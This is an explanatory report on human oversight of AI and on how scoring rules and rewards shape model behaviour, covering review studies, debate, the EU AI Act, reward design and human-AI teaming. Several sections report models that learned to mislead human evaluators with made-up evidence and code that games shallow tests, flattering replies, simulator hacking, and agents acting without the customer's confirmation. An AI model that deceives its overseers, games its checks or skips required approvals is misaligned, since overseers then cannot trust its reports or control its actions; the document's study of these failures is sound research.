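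Only 280 sentences fell into that group. The checker was right on 60.5% of them and people on 71.3%, so using people's verdicts for this group raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The split works because errors are common again among the sentences the reviewer sees. The checker was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but on nearly 40% of these, so 15% of the sentences contained almost half of its mistakes. It made the remaining mistakes, some 125, with more confidence, so no person would review them. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

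They then tried ten kinds of help for the people handling the uncertain sentences. Showing the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people rely on the checker too much. Showing only the search results and quotations the checker had found raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. That benefit disappeared as people improved with practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. A company that tests a review tool on beginners could be wrong about the tool's effect three months later.

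### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a more ambitious form of criticism, in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. The proposal depends on a true claim being easier to defend than a false one against a capable opponent.

In early studies, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but not reliably otherwise. The largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had no hidden text. Its 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with the wrong general idea of the topic. In the main condition, each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between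 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, people questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with the adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because that group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could be chance, since the 507 participants were spread over five conditions, with roughly 100 in each. Judges who are right 58% of the time are also far too unreliable to depend on as overseers.

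The judges were more useful when their verdicts were combined. Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges, and the combined accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement. Across the debate and discussion conditions, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. These confident judges made up only 28% of the total, so someone would still have to handle the rest.

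With AI judges, the outcome depended on the model. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The format also matters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judge did 6.3% better when two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Nobody has shown that the same holds for people.

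None of these methods has yet solved the problem of overseeing a system more capable than the overseer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games. In all four, the overseer's success rate fell as the supervised system got stronger, though for a given gap in ability it was highest in debate.

### When there is more to review than people can read

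In these experiments, everyone had time to look at every output, but at work there can be more outputs than people have time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the shared code.

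The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer did not come close to doubling until the last month. By then the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
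| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Because of this growth, people commented on a smaller share of pull requests but a larger number, roughly 65 compared with 39. The number that no person reviewed grew much faster than the percentages suggest, from about 11 to about 99. Throughout, roughly half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, which, like an approval of an agent's actions, doesn't show whether anyone read the work.

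This evidence comes from one company that was keen on AI and did not limit its use, so the effects may be milder at other firms. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI, with partly similar results. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap vanished after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review.

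Other evidence suggests that reviewers pay more attention to AI-written code when they do look at it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones, though authors merged them faster. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. So the decline in review at their company was general and caused by volume, not by reviewers going easier on AI-written code.

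### What merge and revert rates can show

Through all this, the company's merge rate stayed flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. A manager could take these figures as proof that less human review had done no harm.

The figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI had been adding many obvious faults to the product, somebody would probably have had to undo a lot of work. He and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion, but warn that the figures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

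Merge rates are much less informative about the quality of review, because they measure only the share of outputs that reviewers accept. The reviewer in the first example accepts 932 of 1,000 outputs and catches 30 of the 50 errors. A reviewer who rejected 68 outputs at random would have the same merge rate but catch only about 3 errors.

A revert requires somebody to notice the error later. Suppose that, with the first reviewer, 20 errors get through and people eventually notice 10% of them, which leads to 2 reverts. If the company stops reviewing, all 50 errors get through, and if people still noticed 10%, there would be 5 reverts. But fewer people now know the code, so perhaps they notice only 4%, and the number of reverts is again 2. The revert rate would be nearly unchanged even though the number of errors in the product had more than doubled. He and colleagues have no evidence that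 this happened, but their measures couldn't rule it out because nobody knew how many errors there were to catch.

### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to

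- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

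No provider has to comply yet. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

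Ben Green objected to rules of this kind before the Act existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view, putting a person in charge then makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame. He would instead require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before it adopts the system.

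Defenders of Article 14 can point out that it requires *effective* oversight, mentions automation bias, and places duties on the provider's design as well as on the person overseeing the system. They can also argue that an imperfect overseer is better than none when errors are harmful, since catching 30 of 50 errors prevents 30 harms. But that argument depends on the share of errors overseers catch, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum. It requires that people be able to override the system, but a provider could satisfy much of the list with a clear screen, a training course and a stop button while the overseers approved everything. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that the AI was sometimes wrong and had time and money to check it, yet they did no better than if they had accepted its answers.

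### Testing the overseer

The most direct test is to plant known errors in the overseer's ordinary work, without saying which outputs contain them, and count how many the overseer catches. Chan and colleagues propose a version for AI companies. An AI instructed to sabotage research would work in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, and the score would be the share of its attempts that the company's oversight detects. For a credit or recruitment system, plausible everyday mistakes would be enough, as long as someone removes the missed ones before they affect an applicant.

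Testers need to plant errors because natural ones are too few to measure an overseer's hit rate precisely. If an AI makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 outputs and the overseer catches 6, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 31% to 83%. With 200 planted errors and 120 catches, it narrows to between 53% and 67%. But 200 errors in a week would make any reviewer more alert. To keep errors at 1% of the work, the testers would have to spread them over 20,000 outputs, which may take months. They should count false alarms over the same period, because otherwise the overseer could pass by rejecting everything doubtful.

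The retrospective review that Chan and colleagues recommend would measure the share of outputs that turn out to have defects at each level of oversight. On its own, this could mislead, because managers tend to send the riskiest work to the most careful reviewers, so the most closely reviewed outputs might have the most defects. Assigning the level of review at random, at least for work where a mistake would do little harm, would solve this problem. Having experts inspect a random sample of accepted outputs in depth would also solve it, and would apply sandwiching to a real workplace.

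The result has to beat the simpler alternatives of accepting everything and letting an AI checker decide alone. It also has to come from overseers working at their usual load. A recruiter who catches 60% of planted errors at 50 applications a day may catch a much smaller share at 100, and reviewers' workload at He and colleagues' company doubled in little more than a year.

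## What each role rewards in training

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as to test it. The score then becomes a reward, the number the model is trained to increase. If the rule gives no credit for clarifying questions, a test that uses it doesn't measure them, and training on it can teach the model not to ask them.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and training makes the behaviour behind high numbers more likely. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. The credit for one attempt is

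(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It makes one lucky correct guess and six wrong ones, and writes "I don't know" once. The average reward is 0.125. If credit is measured in standard deviations from that average, the lucky guess gets about +2.6 and the other seven attempts get about −0.4 each. Training reinforces the guess and discourages the honest reply as strongly as the wrong answers.

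A benchmark has this direct effect only if somebody trains a model on its scoring rule. A developer who releases whichever version of a model scores best may favour the same habits more weakly. Researchers can demonstrate the direct effect by training copies of a model with different rewards and comparing them. Outsiders can only guess whether it occurs in the leading commercial models. Developers train these with reinforcement learning too but, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out, have not documented the reward functions. Kulveit and colleagues' view that solo benchmarks steer AI towards replacing people is therefore an inference about incentives, though a reasonable one. The direct evidence comes from experiments on particular models, most of them small.

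### Finishing with nobody to ask

When a program can check the answer, as with mathematics problems, training needs no person. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. As in the solo benchmarks, asking a question or handing the task back earns nothing, so even a poor guess is worth making. *KARL* (2026), a paper on teaching models the limits of their knowledge, cites earlier findings that such training tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

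The obvious repair is to give 0 for "I don't know" and deduct a penalty L for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L, so it pays only when

p > L / (1 + L)

The model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is 1, and more than 75% likely when the penalty is 3.

Training produces this rule only imperfectly. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model practised school mathematics under different penalties. Below a critical penalty, it kept answering, even on most problems where its success rate before training was too low to make answering worthwhile. At 1.25 times that penalty, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had often failed before training and on 1% of the rest. At four times the penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. The model was also getting better at mathematics during training.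 In one run with a low penalty, its accuracy on the problems it answered rose from 71% to 79% within 40 training steps, so answering may become worthwhile before a model has learned to abstain.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that training can also collapse when abstaining is one of the scored actions. GRPO's formula suggests how this could happen. If all eight attempts at a problem end in "I don't know", they all score 0, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them.

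A bare "I don't know" is of little use to the person who asked, so *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model more reward if it also says what is missing, even though nobody is there to supply it. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly identifies the problem. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. If a model would get half of the answerable questions right, a bare refusal has a higher expected reward than answering only when the question is more than 83% likely to be unanswerable. For a refusal with a correct explanation, that threshold falls to 60%.

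### A rater's approval

No program can check the answers in most conversations, so developers use people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the main model is trained to raise the predicted rating. The developer wants correct and useful replies, but this training rewards replies that look good to a rater. A rater who misses errors teaches the model to make more of the same kind, while an overseer who misses them lets them through once.

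*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

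Training made people approve the models' work more often but barely made the work more correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

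In the first row, the evaluators' hit rate fell from 59% to 35%, although they put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while an untrained model's program that evaluators easily recognized as wrong passed 58.3%.

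When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in a control experiment, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the trouble came from the imperfect reward. The programming reward was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, not on human ratings. They chose it because their human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. The programming row therefore shows the danger of any shallow check, human or automatic.

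These models, with about 7 billion parameters, are now outdated. Later work has similar findings but doesn't repeat the whole experiment on a current model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more frequent. Flattery is a related problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found raters more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The withdrawal shows that flattery can reach a released product, but doesn't by itself prove that ratings caused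 it.

### Looking further ahead in the conversation

RLHF usually rewards one reply at a time, and a question seldom looks as helpful as an answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by where the conversation is likely to go next. A simulated user with a hidden goal, played by GPT-4o-mini, continues the conversation from each candidate reply, and the reply's reward is the average over those continuations of

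task score − min(k × length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the conversation, k sets how heavily length counts, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness favours the first reply. A test of correctness gives both zero, since the first is wrong and the second contains no code. Two turns later, the question has led to a correct program, and the reply that asked it gets the higher reward.

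Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. They report an average improvement of 18.5% on document writing, coding and mathematics, but this is relative to low scores. One trained version solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems instead of 12.5%, a difference of at most eight problems in a set of 200. Its interactivity score in document writing rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, which is less surprising because the reward included interactivity.

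The model also learned to ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. If 20 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about roughly 11 of them instead of 3, and about 22 of the clear ones instead of 8. The reward penalized a question only for its length, so a short question lowered the reward very little even if it interrupted someone.

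In a study with 201 participants, each writing a document with one of three assistants, satisfaction was still 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. The assistant instructed to ask questions was slower than both. Participants preferred working with the trained model and thought the documents were better, but they rated their own documents, so an independent reader might not agree.

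### Learning which question to ask

Later methods reward the questions more directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards when a model asks and what it asks, and reports higher task success with shorter dialogues. *IntentRL* (2026) trains research agents with a simulated user that uses fixed rules to check whether a question repeats an earlier one and whether it is relevant to what the user wants. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for the information a question yields, using a GPT-4o simulator that is given the user's real intention.

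A reward for the final result can teach a model to stop asking too early. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a user means. On dialogues that needed two questions, a model trained on example dialogues asked exactly two and then answered correctly 86% of the time, while models trained with two reinforcement-learning methods did so 66% and 62% of the time. On dialogues that needed three questions, the rates fell to 48%, 25% and 20%. The paper's own method roughly matched the example-trained model on two questions and reached 56% on three. Reinforcement learning therefore does not reliably improve on imitating good conversations unless the reward is specific enough.

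One reason, according to *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If an agent asks a good question and later books the wrong hotel, training discourages the question along with the booking. The paper's method has the agent note the information it has and what is still missing before each step. The method then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, so that a useful question can be credited separately from a later mistake.

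### Fitting the simulator's habits

A model trained with a simulated user learns whatever works on that simulator. It might find a phrasing that gets extra hints, or learn that the user always supplies the order number unprompted. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this user-simulator hacking and describes an agent whose training reward kept rising while its performance with other simulators fell. The paper's remedy is a more varied simulator.

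Suh, Raj and colleagues ran the clearest test with people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained copies of one assistant with the same method and reward, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was trained on messages that real users sent to chatbots. Judges then gave each assistant a score out of 100 for its conversations with several simulators.

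| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the simulator built on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Simulator built on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second one, built on separate data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equal when tested only with the role-player, but they differ by about ten points in the other rows. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained on realistic behaviour to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. The assistant trained with the role-player had gained 12 points even with unfamiliar simulators, so a gain with unfamiliar simulators doesn't guarantee any benefit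 to people.

This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which used a role-playing simulator and did please its users. But the two projects used different models, rewards and measures of success, and CollabLLM's simulator was told to copy the style of the user's earlier messages. Role-playing can evidently work, but a rising reward doesn't show that it has worked. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, a more powerful role-player didn't help, while a larger simulator trained on real messages did. Their final measure is also people's preference, which has the weaknesses of any rating.

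Bao and colleagues tested how agents perform when users leave out information. They trained agents with a simulated customer who explained everything, then tested them with about 40% of the customer's sentences replaced by a marker for inaudible speech. Their larger agent's success rate fell by 12.7 points on τ²-bench's shop tasks and by 10.9 on a set of booking tasks. The untrained model lost 14.7 points on the shop tasks, so the weakness there existed before training and remained after it.

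The simple remedies failed. Training with incomplete replies brought no reliable gain. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a missing sentence, but success changed by less than two points. A bonus for recovering lost information came too rarely to change the agent's behaviour. Bao and colleagues' method of comparing similar situations worked better, raising the larger agent's success on booking tasks with incomplete replies from 74.8% to 81.5%. These results all come from simulated users whose missing sentences left a visible trace, unlike real omissions. The researchers also observed agents acting without confirmation after training. The reward measured whether the task was complete, so skipping the customer's approval did not lower it.

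*MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators as practice partners for agents, acknowledges that transfer to real people is untested and that higher rewards do not guarantee any benefit to users. In a persuasion task, for example, success may go against the user's interests.

### Training an AI for the pair

When a human and an AI work as a pair, training can reward the AI for the value of their joint decision. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) examines the implications when the person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the problem alone.

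A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the problem takes effort worth λ, while accepting takes none. If the AI is right with probability p, accepting is worth

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

If the person is right with probability a, solving the problem is worth

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when the first expression is no smaller than the second. Cancelling β and dividing by 1 + β gives

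p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

This is the earlier rule for when an agent should ask, seen from the person's side. If the person is always right (a = 1), an error subtracts as much as a success adds (β = 1), and the effort of doing the work subtracts half as much (λ = 0.5), the threshold for the AI's accuracy is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Below it, the person does the work and the pair gets 0.5, so raising the AI's accuracy from 55% to 74% doesn't improve the pair's result.

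A less accurate AI can make a better partner. In an invented example, two AIs each handle 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones.

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right on easy cases | 90% | 96% |
| Chance of being right on hard cases | 70% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 75.5% |
| Value to the pair, easy cases (person accepts) | 40 | 46 |
| Value to the pair, hard cases (person solves) | 25 | 25 |
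| Total | 65 | 71 |

Ordinary training for accuracy would favour the first AI, while training for the pair's performance would favour the second, because it is less accurate where nobody relies on it but more accurate where people do.

### How much this helped on real data

Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on four real datasets, first for accuracy and then for the pair's expected value. They set a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, so a person working alone would always get 0.5. The expected value gives credit for the probability the AI assigned to the right answer, while the actual value counts only the results of the decisions.

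| Data | Expected value: trained for accuracy → for the pair | Actual value: trained for accuracy → for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

The expected value rose by at most 0.066, and the actual value fell on all four datasets, as it also did with small neural networks. The expected value can rise without any gain in the actual value. For example, if an AI raises its confidence in a correct answer from 80% to 99%, the expected value increases from 0.6 to 0.98, but the person would have accepted the answer anyway, so the actual value is 1 both times.

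On credit risk, the classifier learned to be uncertain about everything, so the person made every decision. Expected value rose from 0.487 to 0.500, but judged by actual results, the pair had lost advice that had been helping. The pattern looks the same in the reoffending figures. Actual value clearly rose only on artificial data designed to illustrate the idea, where it went from 0.593 to 0.654 while the classifier's accuracy fell by 16.5 points.

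The derivation is sound, but the experiments involved no people, so they don't show that training for the pair improves real decisions. The formula assumes a person who is equally accurate on every case, knows how reliable the AI's stated confidence is, and always makes the better choice. Real overseers accept some advice they should reject, and if they accept it when the AI's confidence is below the threshold, the AI's accuracy on those cases matters too. Bansal and colleagues warn that trusting every confident recommendation could be dangerous in practice.

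### Teaching the AI when to hand over

In Bansal and colleagues' set-up, the person decides when to take over. In learning to defer, the AI decides. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two parts together, a classifier that gives an answer and a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should decide. The quantity to minimise is the average of

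(1 − r) × [classifier wrong] + r × [expert wrong]

where r is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if not, and each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

In the X-ray example, suppose 80 of the 100 images are ordinary and 20 are unusual. The AI reads 72 of the ordinary images and 13 of the unusual ones correctly, and the radiologist reads 54 and 16 correctly. Their solo scores are still 85 and 70. If the AI keeps the ordinary images and passes the unusual ones to the radiologist, the pair gets 72 + 16 = 88, more than either alone. The AI is rewarded for deferring here because the radiologist takes the cases it passes on and her answers count.

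To train an AI to defer to an expert, Mozannar and Sontag need only samples of past decisions from the expert, and they prove that their training objective leads to the best rule for when to defer, given enough data. The method can also use knowledge that the AI lacks, because the expert may know things about a case that are not in the classifier's input, as *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) notes. But the recorded decisions have to resemble the expert's later ones. A radiologist who receives only unusual images may tire, or may improve with practice, and either would put the rule out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change in this way.

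The basic formula also doesn't account for the expert's time. If the AI and the expert are equally likely to be right, the AI refers the case to the expert, although most hospitals would prefer it not to. A developer can add a penalty for each referral, much as a benchmark can penalize each question the AI asks.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows the goal, so the AI has to infer it from what the person does. Questions and referrals don't need a separate reward, because any action that reveals the goal leads to better results later. Misleading the person gains the AI nothing, because the reward depends on the real goal rather than on approval.

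Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft-style game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person, not the assistant, sees the plan of the house. Each correct change to a block earns both of them +1, and each incorrect change earns both −1.

With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from the choice of what to do. Their AssistanceZero predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to search for the most useful move. With a simulated person, it built about 27% of the house and cut the person's own building actions from 200 to 158.

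They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They point out that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Training required a model of human behaviour, and the obvious choices were poor.

| Player | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
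| Models trained only to finish the house | 96–97% | 100% |
| Model trained to imitate people | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

Models of people that only pursued the goal were far too fast and predicted people's moves badly. Models that imitated people predicted the moves well, but small errors accumulated and left the houses unfinished. Combining the two approaches came closest to how people behaved, so Laidlaw and colleagues used the combined model to train the final assistant. The imitation data came from only five people in 18 sessions.

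The assistant also worked with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, such as when a player removed one wrong block and it removed others like it. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with an assistant trained by RLHF, which was hard to apply to the game, so its advantage over approval-based training has been argued but not tested.

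They suggest extending the idea to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests hidden from the person, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the person hadn't noticed. CollabLLM already comes close to this, with a hidden goal and a reward for the later conversation. But the chatbot version would also depend on a simulated person, and people's words are harder to predict than the next block they place.

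## What test results lead developers and employers to do

Test scores influence AI even when nobody trains a model on them. Researchers pick problems where a benchmark can show success, developers advertise the scores, and employers use them to decide what to buy. If most tests compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, all these decisions may favour systems that replace people. Two position papers, presented at ICML in 2025 and 2026, make this argument and propose testing people and AI together.

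### Replacement and augmentation

The economic side of the argument goes back to *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), which distinguishes automation from augmentation. In automation, AI substitutes for workers by doing what they already do, and their wages and bargaining power tend to fall. Augmentation uses AI as a complement that lets workers do something new, so employers still need them. *The Turing Trap* argues that augmentation creates more value in the long run. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but nothing close to modern living standards.

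Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, apply this reasoning to benchmarks and call for more tests of pairs, or "centaur evaluations". The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the pair's performance as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the AI's computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The human score H is then f(0, L), the AI's score A is f(K, 0), and the pair's score T is f(K, L). The formula also gives the value of an extra minute of the person's time. Suppose the pair in the X-ray example scores 80 when the radiologist spends two minutes on each image and 86 when she spends five. Each extra minute adds 2 points, which the hospital can weigh against her pay. The AI alone scores 85, so a test with a two-minute limit would favour the AI and a test with a five-minute limit would favour the pair.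 Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own evaluations are still in preparation.

Kulveit and colleagues share the economic concern but put more weight on the abilities that solo tests don't measure. These include asking questions, giving useful explanations, adapting to a partner's expertise and helping the partner learn. They cite an experiment on creative work by Chen and Chan, in which non-experts came closer to experts' quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the drafts, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to its text. A benchmark of the model's own writing would not have predicted either result.

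Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing:

| Tier | Who takes part | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI alone | Quick screening for basic capabilities |
| 2 | The AI and a stand-in for the person | Trying out ways of working together |
| 3 | The AI and real people | Systems close to deployment, or a baseline in a new field |

A high score in the third tier would not guarantee that people keep their jobs. If an AI lets each radiologist read twice as many X-rays, the hospital needs half as many radiologists unless the number of X-rays grows. In Brynjolfsson's example of jet engines, each pilot could carry far more passengers per hour, but demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Benchmarks don't measure demand, so they can't show whether employment will rise or fall.

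### From benchmark to product

On the project's page, Haupt argues that if developers measure how well language models do human tasks, they will improve the models at those tasks and not at working with people. "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily," he concludes. This is true only if benchmarks direct research, the research produces models that are better at working alone than at helping, and companies respond by replacing staff.

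Most researchers would agree that benchmarks direct research, but how strongly is unclear. Kulveit and colleagues don't measure the effect, and they note that economists' models of automation seldom include leaderboards, publication norms or benchmark design. Benchmarks also affect buyers. Haupt and Brynjolfsson point out in their lay summary that people need to know which systems are good at a task before they choose one.

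Some direct evidence suggests that being good at a task is different from being good at helping with it. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had language models do seven realistic work tasks themselves, and also write advice for a weaker model that then did the work. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the model that did best alone was beaten as an adviser on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks the weaker model did better with no advice, and only one adviser improved its average performance.

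However, the worker and the judges in this experiment were all language models. A person might ignore bad advice or make better use of good advice. People in ChatBench did somewhat better with the stronger model, so solo scores seem to be related to how useful a model is to people, but not closely enough to choose a model by them.

The link from models to staffing has the least support. Brynjolfsson himself lists reasons to automate that don't depend on how AI is tested. A manager can swap a machine into one known task and easily measure the improvement. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget. In 2021, the top US federal tax rate was 37% on income from labour but 20% on long-term capital gains. Data on use are slight evidence against the link. Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic's index of how people use its models classified 52% of tasks as augmenting people,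 up from 47% in 2025, although most benchmarks still tested models alone. The index is one company's automatic classification and doesn't show what happened to anyone's job.

Developers would therefore learn something from pair tests that they don't learn from solo tests, but it is much less certain that pair tests would also change what employers do with AI.

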